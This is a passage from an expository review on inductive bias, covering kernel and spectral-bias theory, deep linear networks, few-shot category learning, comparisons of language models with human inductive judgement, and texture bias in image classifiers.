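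Two systems can therefore share an inductive bias even if no neuron in one is tuned like any neuron in the other, so failing to find matching units in a network and a brain is not evidence that they generalise differently. Tuning may still matter for other reasons. For instance, the mouse's actual code used much less total activity than random rotations of it.

The way a learner generalises from single examples also reveals its kernel, apart from the overall scale, because after one example with a target of 1, the readout's prediction for a second stimulus is $K(\theta^1,\theta)/K(\theta^1,\theta^1)$. Bordelon and Pehlevan suggest inferring an animal's kernel from its learning curves on several tasks and then looking for a brain area whose kernel matches. A match would connect behaviour to a particular population of neurons, provided the animal learns with a linear readout of a fixed code.

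### Spectral bias

A kernel for thousands of stimuli is hard to interpret as a table. It becomes clearer when decomposed into eigenfunctions $\psi_k$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_k$:

$$K(\theta, \theta') = \sum_k \lambda_k\, \psi_k(\theta)\, \psi_k(\theta').$$

Each eigenfunction assigns a number to every stimulus, and its eigenvalue measures how much the population's activity varies in step with those numbers.

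In the case of the mangoes, suppose one neuron's activity is 2 above its resting level for soft mangoes and 2 below for hard ones, while a second neuron's activity is 1 above for red and 1 below for green. Over the four combinations of softness and colour, the kernel has two eigenfunctions. One is softness, with eigenvalue 2, and the other is colour, with eigenvalue 0.5. The readout then gets the shopper's examples, soft red (sweet, 1) and hard green (sour, −1). Its output for a soft green mango is

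$$\frac{2 - 0.5}{2 + 0.5} = 0.6,$$

so it expects the mango to be sweet. If the colour neuron had the stronger response, the output would be −0.6. The examples are the same in both cases, and the eigenvalues decide between the two rules.

For the general case, Bordelon and Pehlevan write the target as a sum of eigenfunctions, $y(\theta) = \sum_k v_k \psi_k(\theta)$, and use methods from statistical physics to estimate the error averaged over possible sets of $P$ examples. On average, the readout recovers a fraction

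$$\frac{\lambda_k P}{\lambda_k P + \kappa}$$

of component $k$, where $\kappa$ is the same for all components and shrinks as $P$ grows. The readout has effectively learned a component once $P$ is much larger than $\kappa/\lambda_k$, so components with large eigenvalues need the fewest examples. This is spectral bias.

Spectral bias helps only when the task depends on components with large eigenvalues. To measure how well a code suits a task, Bordelon and Pehlevan use the cumulative power

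$$C(k) = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} v_\ell^2}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{\infty} v_\ell^2},$$

which is the share of the target that lies in the first $k$ eigenfunctions, ordered from the largest eigenvalue down. In the code that favours softness, $C(1)$ is 1 for the rule "soft mangoes are sweet" and 0 for the rule "red mangoes are sweet". The faster $C(k)$ rises, the fewer examples the readout needs.

No code suits every task. In one simulation, 12 examples were enough for almost perfect learning of a slowly varying target with a code whose neurons' responses changed smoothly with the stimulus, but not with one whose responses changed rapidly. The result was the reverse for a fast-varying target. With 120 examples, both codes supported perfect learning of both targets. In the same way, a network and a brain could perform alike after long training and still have quite different inductive biases, which would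 show only when examples are scarce.

The best code also depends on how many examples the learner will get. In another simulation, the target was a single bump, and the codes differed in how wide a range of stimuli each neuron responded to. With ten examples, the best width suited the width of the bump and the narrowest code did worst, but with many examples the narrowest code did best.

### Easy and hard tasks for the mouse visual cortex

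Bordelon and Pehlevan decomposed the kernel of the mouse recordings and found that its eigenfunctions were roughly sine waves over the angle of the grating. Slower waves had larger eigenvalues, so tasks in which the correct answer changes slowly with angle should be easier to learn from the code. They tested this with two tasks that divided the angles into a positive and a negative class, one with a few wide bands and one with many narrow bands. The readout made fewer errors on the wide bands at every number of examples, and its learning curves matched the predicted ones. The two directions in which the population's activity varied most were enough to separate the classes in the wide-band task, but the top four were not enough in the narrow-band task.

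Telling photographs of birds from those of mice was hard with this code. $C(k)$ rose roughly in a straight line, which means that the distinction was spread evenly over the eigenfunctions. When reconstructing natural images, the readout needed fewer examples to learn coarse patterns of light and dark than to learn fine detail.

A simulated readout learned these tasks from recordings; the mice themselves did not learn them. For the gratings, Bordelon and Pehlevan first averaged about 45 responses for each small range of angles, which removed most of the trial-to-trial variation. Their results therefore show what a linear readout could learn from this area under favourable conditions. A mouse that had to recognise birds would presumably use later visual areas as well.

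They also modeled the primary visual cortex to see where its biases might come from. This area contains simple cells, which respond to a grating at a particular angle only if its stripes fall in the right places, and complex cells, which respond to the angle wherever the stripes fall. In the model, a higher proportion of complex cells made tasks about angle easier to learn, but a population of complex cells alone could not learn tasks about the position of the stripes. Responding regardless of position is an inductive bias that helps only if position doesn't matter to the task. For a task that needed both angle and position, the best mixture of cells depended on the number of examples.

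### How learning builds a kernel

Bordelon and Pehlevan take the code as given. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, show how learning could produce it. They study deep linear networks, which have a hidden layer between input and output but whose units only add up weighted inputs, with no nonlinear function. The input $x$ identifies an item, such as a canary, and the network learns to output the item's properties, such as being able to fly:

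$$h = W^1 x, \qquad \hat{y} = W^2 h = W^2 W^1 x.$$

The hidden layer changes how the network learns, because the change in each weight matrix depends on the current values of the other. It doesn't expand what the network can represent, since a single weight matrix could compute the same outputs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) counts deep linear networks and kernel regression among the solvable cases that give intuition about realistic networks, and compares these cases to the harmonic oscillator in physics.

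Everything the network learns comes from the correlations between items and properties. A singular value decomposition splits the table of these correlations, $\Sigma^{yx}$, into modes:

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u^\alpha (v^\alpha)^T.$$

Each mode links a contrast between items, $v^\alpha$, to a contrast between properties, $u^\alpha$. For example, one mode might distinguish the canary and salmon from the oak and rose, and link this to the contrast between moving and having roots. The singular value $s_\alpha$ is the mode's strength, and it is larger when the mode accounts for more of the data.

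If training starts from small random weights and proceeds by backpropagation in small steps, and if the inputs are uncorrelated, the strength of each mode inside the network follows an S-shaped curve:

$$a_\alpha(t) = \frac{s_\alpha\, e^{2 s_\alpha t/\tau}}{e^{2 s_\alpha t/\tau} - 1 + s_\alpha/a_\alpha^0}.$$

Here $a_\alpha^0$ is the initial strength and $\tau$ sets the time scale. A mode that starts at a tiny value $\epsilon$ takes about $(\tau/s_\alpha)\ln(s_\alpha/\epsilon)$ to come within $\epsilon$ of its full strength. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a mode of strength 3 takes $2.7\tau$ and a mode of strength 1 takes $6.9\tau$. Without a hidden layer, the time is $\tau \ln(s_\alpha/\epsilon)$, which is $8.0\tau$ for the stronger mode and $6.9\tau$ for the weaker one, so the network learns both at about the same time.

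To apply this to categories, Saxe and colleagues generated data from an evolutionary tree, in which each property passes down the branches with a small chance of changing on each. Broader distinctions had larger singular values, so a deep network trained on such data separates animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and individual species last. Psychologists have long argued that children's concepts develop in the same order.

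The theory also explains some temporary errors in learning. After the network has learned that animals differ from plants, but before it has separated birds from fish, its estimate that a salmon can fly rises, then later falls. Children similarly believe things nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. A network without a hidden layer never makes errors of this kind.

The theory has more trouble explaining naming. People learn and use names at an intermediate level, such as "bird", faster than broader or narrower ones. Word frequency may explain part of this, but experiments with artificial categories that control for frequency often find the same advantage. In the tree-structured data, the broadest distinction always has the advantage. Saxe and colleagues can produce an intermediate advantage by making categories at that level very different from one another, but they still have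 to show that real categories have this structure.

### From broad to narrow generalisation

Suppose someone tells the network that a canary has a new property, and the network changes only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. Saxe and colleagues show that it then extends the property from item $i$ to item $j$ with strength

$$\hat{y} = \frac{h_j \cdot h_i}{\lVert h_i \rVert^2}.$$

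This is the same ratio of kernel entries that gave 0.8 for the green mango, but here the hidden representations are learned. Item $i$'s coordinate for mode $\alpha$ is $\sqrt{a_\alpha(t)}\,v_i^\alpha$, so the kernel changes each time the network learns another mode.

In an example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, a mode common to all four has strength 3, the animal–plant mode has strength 1 and the bird–fish mode has strength 0.5. When the network has learned only the common mode, it extends a canary's new property fully, with a value of 1, to both the salmon and the oak. After it learns the animal–plant mode, the salmon still gets 1 but the oak gets 0.5. After it also learns the bird–fish mode, the salmon gets 0.6 and the oak gets 0.4.

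Children's generalisations narrow in a similar way. A young child who learns that canaries are warm-blooded may extend this to distantly related animals, while an older child extends it only to close relatives. The match is qualitative, since Saxe and colleagues did not fit the network to children's answers. Other theories of conceptual development also address the change, but in the network, one learning rule and one unchanging set of data are enough to produce it, without any special mechanism.

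### When two networks reach the same kernel

Two networks can learn the same task from the same data and still end up with different kernels. In a fully trained deep linear network, the weights have the form

$$W^1 = Q\sqrt{S}\,V^T, \qquad W^2 = U\sqrt{S}\,Q^{-1},$$

where $U$, $S$ and $V$ hold the modes and their strengths, and $Q$ can be any invertible matrix. $Q$ cancels in the product $W^2W^1$, so it has no effect on the network's answers. It does affect the similarities between items in the hidden layer, which are the entries of

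$$V\sqrt{S}\,Q^T Q\,\sqrt{S}\,V^T.$$

If training starts from small weights, $Q$ stays close to a rotation, so $Q^TQ$ is close to the identity matrix and the table is approximately $VSV^T$, which depends only on the data. Networks that start from different small weights therefore develop different units but nearly the same kernel. If training starts from large weights, $Q$ can stretch the space as well as rotate it, and each network may have its own kernel.

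Small initial weights lead to rich learning, which reshapes a network's internal features. Lazy learning mostly refits the readout on features fixed by the initial weights. Two lazy networks can therefore behave identically on everything they have learned but have different kernels, which give them different biases about what they learn next.

Neuroscientists have found that the similarity structure of high-level visual areas is much the same in different people, and even in humans and monkeys, although individual neurons vary. Saxe and colleagues speculate that these brains may all have arrived at solutions with near-minimal weights in a common environment. For humans and monkeys, common descent is at least as good an explanation, because they could have inherited similar wiring.

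The theory predicts that, in a network with minimal weights, the matrix of similarities between outputs is the square of the matrix for the hidden layer. Two distinctions with strengths 3 and 1 in neural activity should therefore have strengths 9 and 1 in behaviour. Saxe and colleagues cite some evidence that behaviour separates categories more strongly than neural activity does, but nobody had tested the exact relation when they wrote.

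Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe every set of weights that lets a two-layer linear network solve a given task. Most solutions put almost no constraint on the hidden layer, and in one of them the items' representations form the outline of an elephant. Only solutions that minimise certain quantities fix the kernel. Minimising the total size of the weights gives a kernel that mixes the structure of the task with similarities among the inputs, whereas minimising the size of the hidden activity plus the readout weights gives one that reflects the task alone. Two efficient systems could therefore have different kernels because they minimise different quantities.

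Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights favours a task-like kernel in these networks, because the damage from that noise grows with the size of the hidden activity and the readout weights. Neither low error on new data nor robustness to noise in the inputs favours such a kernel. Synapses are noisy, so brains may be under pressure to develop task-like kernels, and so may artificial networks whose training keeps their weights small.

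This is compatible with the result that the kernel determines generalisation, because the two results concern different situations. When a network has already learned a task, its readout can compensate for an odd hidden geometry, so only the overall function matters. A new readout learning a new task from a few examples cannot compensate this way, so the geometry shapes its predictions. Accuracy on a familiar task is therefore weak evidence about a system's kernel, much weaker than the system's first predictions on a new task.

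To see whether the same freedom exists in nonlinear networks, Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits. They then changed its weights so that the hidden responses formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. Separately, they altered trained networks without changing their outputs, such as by rescaling units or adding useless ones. The altered networks classified new digits as well as the originals, but most lost accuracy faster when noise disturbed the weights.

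### Learning a category from a few examples

The kernel theory covers any task. For the common case of learning a new category, Sorscher and colleagues (2022) worked out which aspects of the geometry matter. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) sets out this theory and compares artificial networks with monkey brains.

Different photographs of coatis evoke somewhat different patterns of activity, and together these patterns form a cloud of points, which neuroscientists call an object manifold. The model learner sees $m$ examples from each of two new categories and averages the $m$ patterns in each to get a prototype. It then assigns a new image to the category with the nearer prototype. Its error on category $a$ is approximately $H(\text{SNR}_a)$, where $H(x)$ is the area under a standard bell curve beyond $x$ and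 the main terms of the signal-to-noise ratio are

$$\text{SNR}_a = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\lVert \Delta x_0 \rVert^2 + (R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1)/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{mD_a} + \dfrac{\lVert \Delta x_0 \cdot U_b \rVert^2}{m} + \lVert \Delta x_0 \cdot U_a \rVert^2}}.$$

In the numerator, $\lVert \Delta x_0 \rVert$ is the distance between the centres of the two clouds, relative to the spread $R_a$ of cloud $a$. The second term is a bias that appears when the clouds differ in size. In the denominator, $D_a$ is the number of dimensions in which cloud $a$ varies appreciably. The last two terms measure how far each cloud spreads along the line between the centres. The term for cloud $a$ is not divided by $m$, so adding examples cannot remove the error caused by that cloud's spread along the line.

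If the clouds are the same size and don't spread along this line, the ratio simplifies to $\frac{1}{2}\lVert \Delta x_0 \rVert^2\sqrt{mD_a}$. If $\lVert \Delta x_0 \rVert^2$ is 0.25 and the cloud has 16 dimensions, one example gives a ratio of 0.5 and an error of about 31%. Using four examples reduces the error to about 16%, as does using one example with 64 dimensions. Extra dimensions help because an example's deviation from the centre is then less likely to align with the new image's deviation, so the two rarely combine to cause an error.

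Storing many familiar categories instead favors clouds with few dimensions, because a given number of neurons can then keep more categories linearly separable. A code that is best for storing old categories will therefore not be best for learning new ones. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) derives a related trade-off for tasks that depend on the same hidden variables. The total strength of the signal matters most when there are few examples, but with many examples it matters more that the code keeps the variables separate from one another and from noise.

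Li and colleagues report that the few-shot theory predicted errors well for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and for recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage in object recognition. In both the network and the monkey, learning from a few examples worked better at later stages than at earlier ones. But the geometry behind this improvement differed. In ResNet50, the dimensionality of the clouds rose steeply in the early layers and fell in the later ones. In the macaque, it was far lower in V4, an intermediate visual area, than in the corresponding network layer, and it rose from V4 to inferior temporal cortex.

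Human brain scans also point to a difference. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) reports that areas of the visual cortex differed in how well they supported few-shot learning, mainly because the distance between the clouds' centres varied. Across most layers of deep networks, the number of dimensions mattered most. This result should be read with some caution because the published study relies partly on synthetic brain activity from a network trained to predict the scans, which let the researchers test about a million pairs of concepts. Still, both comparisons suggest that networks and brains can gain the same ability through different changes in geometry.

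The theory has been useful beyond single images. Li and colleagues describe how a rotation can closely align an image network's object prototypes with a text model's representations of the corresponding words. The alignment extended to new objects, so a description in words was enough to tell new categories of image apart. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) applies the theory to visual puzzles, where each cloud represents an abstract rule instead of an object, to explain how well networks generalise to rules that were not in their training data.

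### Learning that changes the code

The kernel and few-shot results assume that the code stays fixed while the readout learns, but brains only sometimes meet this condition. Bordelon and Pehlevan cite experiments in which monkeys learned to judge noisy visual motion. As the theory assumes, training changed activity in an area involved in decisions but not in the sensory area that provides its input. Learning other perceptual tasks changes sensory neurons considerably. In *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network*, training on odours changed the geometry of the neural responses, making the trained odours easier to classify. If the code changes during learning, the kernel measured beforehand no longer determines how the animal will generalise.

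A fixed kernel is sometimes still a good approximation. Li and colleagues explain that training changes the average kernel only slightly in very wide networks. When they trained a network with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, it did much better than a network of the same width with random hidden features. But an infinitely wide network, whose kernel doesn't change at all, did about as well as the trained one.

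People seem to have an advantage over a fixed network code with a simple readout. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes a benchmark that compared people with models combining image networks and several simple learning rules. With fewer than ten examples of a new object, people learned faster than the strongest of these models. The human code may have a better kernel for such objects, or people may do more than adjust a readout. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

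The claim about rotation also depends on the type of noise. Real neurons respond differently each time the same stimulus appears. If this variability follows a bell curve, rotating the code and its noise together leaves generalisation unchanged. But if each neuron's variability depends on its own firing rate, as in the Poisson model that neuroscientists often use, two codes with the same kernel can support different levels of accuracy.

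Linearity restricts Saxe and colleagues' theory more than Bordelon and Pehlevan's, which allows neurons to have any nonlinear response to the stimulus. A linear network that receives softness and colour as separate inputs cannot learn that fruit is sweet when it is either soft and red or hard and green, and sour otherwise, because the effect of softness depends on colour. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that their theory also leaves out reasoning about causes, computations that depend on context, and keeping track of who did what to whom.

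## Experiments on inductive judgement and rule learning

In experiments on property induction, psychologists might tell people that robins have sesamoid bones and ask how likely it is that all birds have them. They choose properties that people know little about, so that the answers depend mostly on how people think robins relate to other birds. The answers show a learner's inductive bias, and researchers can put the same questions to a language model.

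### Robins, penguins and all birds

In 1990 Osherson and colleagues described thirteen regularities in people's answers. One is typicality. People treat robins as better evidence about all birds than penguins are, because robins are more typical birds. Another is diversity, which makes people more willing to extend a property to all mammals if hippos and hamsters share it than if hippos and rhinos do. A third is monotonicity, which means that extra examples usually strengthen a conclusion. There are exceptions. People find it plausible that bees share a property with flies, but less so if orangutans have it too, because the property no longer seems specific to insects.

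Osherson and colleagues explained these effects with the similarity-coverage model. In this model, the strength of an argument from a set of examples $P$ to a whole category $C$ is

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\,\max_{p \in P}\,\text{sim}(p, c),$$

which is the average similarity between each member of the category and the example most like it. Take a category of hippos, rhinos, hamsters and mice. Let hippos and rhinos have a similarity of 0.9, hamsters and mice the same, and every other pair 0.2. Hippos and rhinos together cover the category with a strength of 0.6, while hippos and hamsters reach 0.95. For a conclusion about a single species, the model also counts that species' similarity to the nearest example, and $C$ becomes the smallest category that contains every animal in the argument. Adding orangutans to flies enlarges $C$ from insects to animals, so coverage falls.

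Many of these effects therefore require little more than a sensible measure of similarity between animals. A linear readout of a fixed code would also generalize a property more strongly to more similar animals. A language model that does the same probably judges similarity between animals much as people do, but it could still weigh evidence differently.

Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, tested eleven of the effects on people and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each effect they built 72 pairs of arguments, 24 each about mammals, birds and vehicles, for a total of 792 pairs. In each pair, theory predicted which argument people would find stronger. The final data came from 110 people, who each compared the arguments in 66 pairs on a six-point scale. Both models judged every pair.

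GPT-3.5 did poorly, and its choices often seemed to depend on which argument came first. GPT-4 agreed with people on similarity and typicality in all three domains, and also on monotonicity when the conclusion was about a whole category. It did not match people on cases like the flies and orangutans. People preferred the shorter argument for birds and vehicles and had no clear preference for mammals, while GPT-4 preferred the longer argument in all three domains. Its written reasoning often treated any additional example as more support. Han and colleagues suggest that people assume a helpful speaker chose the examples, so they wonder why the speaker would mention orangutans when the question is about bees.

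The people in this experiment did not show the diversity effect, and in two of the six comparisons they preferred the less diverse examples. GPT-4 did show the effect for conclusions about all mammals and all birds, so it matched the textbook account of human reasoning more closely than the people did. One possible reason is that its training text included descriptions of the effect.

In a second experiment, 610 people rated 1,168 individual arguments from 0 to 100. For conclusions about one species, GPT-4's ratings matched theirs nearly as well as the similarity-coverage model's predictions did when that model used human similarity ratings. For conclusions about all mammals drawn from a single example, GPT-4's ratings did not correlate with people's. GPT-3.5 did better on these arguments. Han and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback had made GPT-4 less likely to go beyond established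 facts.

Later studies have used other models and narrower questions. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested four open models on questions such as whether corgis are "daxable", given that dogs are. The models answered yes for members of the category and no for other things in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the test set. They also answered yes more readily when the two categories were more similar, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 when similarity was derived from human judgements. People's inferences also depend on both category membership and similarity. Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people extend a property of birds to robins more readily than to penguins, although they agree that penguins are birds.

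Wording also affects people's inductions. From about age four, children extend a property to a given bear most readily after hearing that "all bears" have it, less after "bears" and least after "some bears". In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) first checked whether ten models that handle images and text could recognise the animals and understood "all" and "some". Only two passed, both from the Qwen3-VL family, and both then showed the same order as children. The middle layers of the larger model represented sentences with "every bear" much like those with "all bears", and sentences with "certain bears" much like those with "some bears". Similar wording therefore cannot fully explain the result, though Padmanabhan and colleagues did not test whether these representations cause the model's answers.

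Larger recent models can do well on induction problems with a right answer. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) reports high accuracy for seven models, including GPT-5.4, when the tree of categories is shallow and a single hypothesis is enough. But accuracy doesn't show that a model generalises as people do. The studies after 2023 that compared models with people looked at other effects, so they don't show whether the leading models of 2026 still treat a fact about orangutans as evidence about bees.

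### Inferring a rule from examples

In the number game, a player sees one or more numbers from a hidden set between 1 and 100 and judges which other numbers belong to it. Told that 15 belongs, people give some credit to nearby numbers and some to multiples of 5. A Bayesian model that describes their answers well gives each possible set $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$ and updates it on $n$ examples $X$:

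$$P(h \mid X) \propto P(h)\left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}.$$

The second factor is higher for small sets, because a given example is less likely to be drawn from a large one. After 2 and 8, for instance, it is about 69 times higher for the six powers of two from 2 to 64 than for the fifty even numbers. To judge a new number, the model adds the probabilities of all the sets that contain it.

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave 255 sets of examples to o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and compared its answers with existing human data. After a single example, o1-mini mostly accepted only that number. It began to generalise with two examples, and with four it was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were. A version of the Bayesian model with no prior, which picks the set that makes the examples most likely, fitted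 o1-mini best and people worst. This explains why o1-mini failed to generalise from one example, since the smallest set that contains a number is that number alone.

This result will soon be outdated, because o1-mini is a 2024 model and the other three models in the study were even less systematic. The prompt was also minimal, and some of o1-mini's caution may come from how it interpreted the question.

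With harder rules, language models can be as accurate as people. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) used an experiment in which people work out what makes a coloured shape "wudsy". The 112 rules range from "blue" to "the same shape as a yellow object". A learner labels a group of shapes and then sees the correct labels, repeating this for 25 groups. Over the last quarter of the shapes, people were right 83.5% of the time and Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, was right 84.0% of the time.

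Equal accuracy did not mean that the learned rules were the same. GPT-4 labelled shapes well and described rules that matched its own labels over 95% of the time, but these descriptions were often wrong. When the true rule compared one shape with others, GPT-4 listed features instead. For example, it described "the only blue object" as "small blue rectangle or triangle". None of its final descriptions of such rules was correct, while a Bayesian model with built-in logical operators recovered 23% of these rules. People may also rely on rough lists of features, but participants in the original experiment described their rules too vaguely to tell.

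Loo and colleagues then adjusted about 2% of Gemma's weights to match people's answers and tested it on new sequences of shapes. The tuned model explained 84.8% of the variance in human responses, more than the best Bayesian model, and its accuracy rose and fell at many of the same points as people's. A copy trained on the correct labels was more accurate but explained only 57.6%, and the original model explained even less. The benefit extended to 20 rules left out of the training but hardly at all to rules about the majority or minority colour, which used a concept missing from the other rules. Loo and colleagues conclude that the tuned model performs computations similar to people's. A more cautious reading is that Gemma had considerably less of the human bias before tuning and could learn much of it from people's answers.

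### Composition and biases that training installs

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were poor models of the mind because they lacked systematic compositionality, the ability to recombine known parts. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". A system of symbols and rules guarantees this, while a network might learn one sentence without the other. Critics replied that specialised networks could be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, and people less so. But for decades, networks trained on perfectly systematic data failed to generalise systematically.

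Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni responded in 2023 with a new way of training a standard transformer. They invented small languages in which one word might stand for a red circle and another might mean "repeat three times". The learner saw a few instructions with their correct outputs and then had to carry out new combinations. Lake and Baroni trained the network on a long series of these languages, changing the meanings of the words from one to the next. Memorising meanings therefore did not help, and the network could improve only by getting better at working them out from the examples and combining them. This is meta-learning, in which training on many learning problems makes a network better at learning new ones.

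Lake and Baroni's network gave the correct output in a new language about as often as people did, roughly four times in five, and made some of the same mistakes. But the shared mistakes came partly from the training, because Lake and Baroni had included typical human mistakes in the training answers.

R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025) used a method called prior distillation to transfer a bias from a Bayesian model into a neural network. They drew many artificial languages from a prior that favours languages with simple descriptions, and trained a network to learn each one from a few examples. After each language, they adjusted the weights from which the network would start learning the next. By the end, the starting weights encoded the prior. The network could learn new languages of this kind from few examples, as the Bayesian model could, although it contained no explicit rules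 or symbols. A network of the same design with random starting weights learned them much less well.

Both experiments changed a network's inductive biases without changing its architecture. So if a trained network generalises like a person, the bias may not come from its architecture, and the match is no evidence that its wiring resembles the brain's. A network that fails when trained from scratch may still have an architecture capable of the human bias. People's bias for combining parts could likewise come from evolution, childhood experience or both.

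*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reassesses Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. It argues that networks now match people well enough in composition, novelty and fast learning that these abilities no longer show that human thought is symbolic. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure that did not occur in its training text. The paper also acknowledges that a misspelling or a change in capitalisation can lead a language model to comply with a dangerous request, which is closer to the piecemeal behaviour Fodor and Pylyshyn described.

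Griffiths and colleagues accept the objection that the symbols have only moved into the training data, since rules generated the invented languages and people wrote the text. They propose that symbolic systems describe the problems that minds and networks have to solve, while networks describe how a mind solves them approximately. That division is reasonable, but it makes the resemblance weaker evidence of convergence, because a network that acquires a bias from problems people designed to convey it has not reached that bias independently.

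### How much data children and models need

Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people learn a language from roughly 10 to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions. They take this gap as evidence that networks trained from scratch lack human-like inductive biases.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how far better methods can close the gap between the amount of language that models and children need to learn. Entrants may train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. In the first year, the best entries scored higher on the competition's tests of grammar and understanding than some models trained on trillions of words. In 2024, entries that used more computation tended to score higher, and none of those trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baseline. The results show that much of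 grammar can be learned from about as many words as a child encounters, but not that the models learn as efficiently as children, because many went through the same text repeatedly.

A child's experience also differs in kind from a set of labelled photographs. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on about 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore on and off between the ages of six and 25 months. The network learned which words tended to accompany which images. Given a word and four pictures from the recordings, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Because nobody composed the images for a dataset, this is better evidence of independent learning than a similar score on labelled photographs would be. But people still supplied the words, and linking "ball" to balls is far easier than judging whether other birds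 share a property of robins.

The size of the data gap between children and language models depends on which part of a model's learning is compared with childhood. The gap is enormous if training corresponds to childhood. If training instead corresponds to evolution, the fairer comparison is with learning from the prompt, where a trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples, and the gap is much smaller. Children also have innate biases, and nobody knows how many words of training would have the same effect.

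### Copied judgements and independent induction

A language model that extends a property from robins to sparrows may be repeating something that people wrote. Researchers prevent the simplest form of copying by inventing the property, but the model can still learn from human text that robins and sparrows are alike. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented the entities as well as the properties. They arranged eight entities with nonsense names in a tree, so that entities on the same branch shared more properties. They mixed sentences stating individual properties into the language models' ordinary training text, but never described the tree.

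One entity also had a property that the text never mentioned for its nearest neighbour. The models learned to give the neighbour a higher probability of having this property than of having properties of more distant entities. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties, this difference disappeared. In a model with a billion parameters, they could reconstruct the whole tree from the similarities between the entities' representations after training, but not before. Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts this for linear networks, and the prediction also held in this transformer.

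No human judgement about these entities existed for the models to copy, so they must have induced the categories. But the models had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary text, and those trained on more of it generally showed stronger induction. The additional text may have merely improved their grasp of language, or it may have taught them to reason inductively, since it contains many cases of people reasoning from one member of a category to another. Sobotka and colleagues varied the amount of earlier text but not its content, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

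Larger models induced less than smaller ones from the same data. They learned the individual facts faster, and Sobotka and colleagues suspect that this made grouping the entities less necessary. This result fits poorly with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which relies on the assumption that larger networks tend more strongly towards simple fits. But the experiment tested that assumption narrowly, with only eight entities and a fixed amount of training.

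Researchers could test whether networks copy human judgements or make inductions independently by having people and networks learn about the same invented world. Each creature in it would belong to a branch of a family tree and to a group that cuts across the tree, such as a habitat. It would share as many properties with its neighbours on the tree as with the others in its cross-cutting group. The learners would then be told that one creature has a new property and judge which others have it. Because the shared properties would support both kinds of group equally, a consistent preference for one would have to come from the learner.

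If people prefer the tree, the researchers would then train two networks of the same design, one on human text and the other on an equal amount of computer-generated text that describes other invented worlds and contains no human judgements. Both networks would then learn the facts about the creatures. If only the network trained on human text prefers the tree, it probably took the preference from that text. If both prefer it, copying is not needed to explain the match. The computer-generated text would have to use trees and cross-cutting groups equally often, because otherwise the researchers would be building in the bias themselves, as in prior distillation. Repeating the test with a different architecture would show whether the preference depends on the network's design.

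## Experiments on what vision systems treat as the same

A system's invariances are the changes to an image that leave its response the same, and each one is a form of generalisation. People, for example, still recognise a cat in shadow, from behind or in a line drawing. An image classifier may identify a cat correctly only because people labelled its training images, so altering the picture in ways the labels never covered is a more informative test. If two images evoke identical activity in a layer, any readout of that layer must give the same output for both.

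### Cats with elephant skin

A photograph of a cat shows a cat's outline and a cat's fur. A network could learn to rely on either because both fit the labels, just as the four mangoes didn't separate softness from colour. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) separated the two with cue-conflict images, which combine one object's shape with another's texture.

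The researchers began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures such as elephant skin. Four convolutional networks had classified all these pictures correctly. The researchers then made 1,280 combinations with a style-transfer algorithm, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit feedback processing in the brain. They then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

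The shape-bias score is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t},$$

where $n_s$ counts the answers that match the object's shape and $n_t$ those that match its texture. Answers that match neither don't count. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. All four had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

To test whether the architecture was responsible, Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs had a shape bias of 81%. Overall shape had been largely unnecessary for classifying the original photographs. A network that could combine evidence only from patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of the original photographs, compared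 with 10% of the repainted ones.

### Faults in the cue-conflict test

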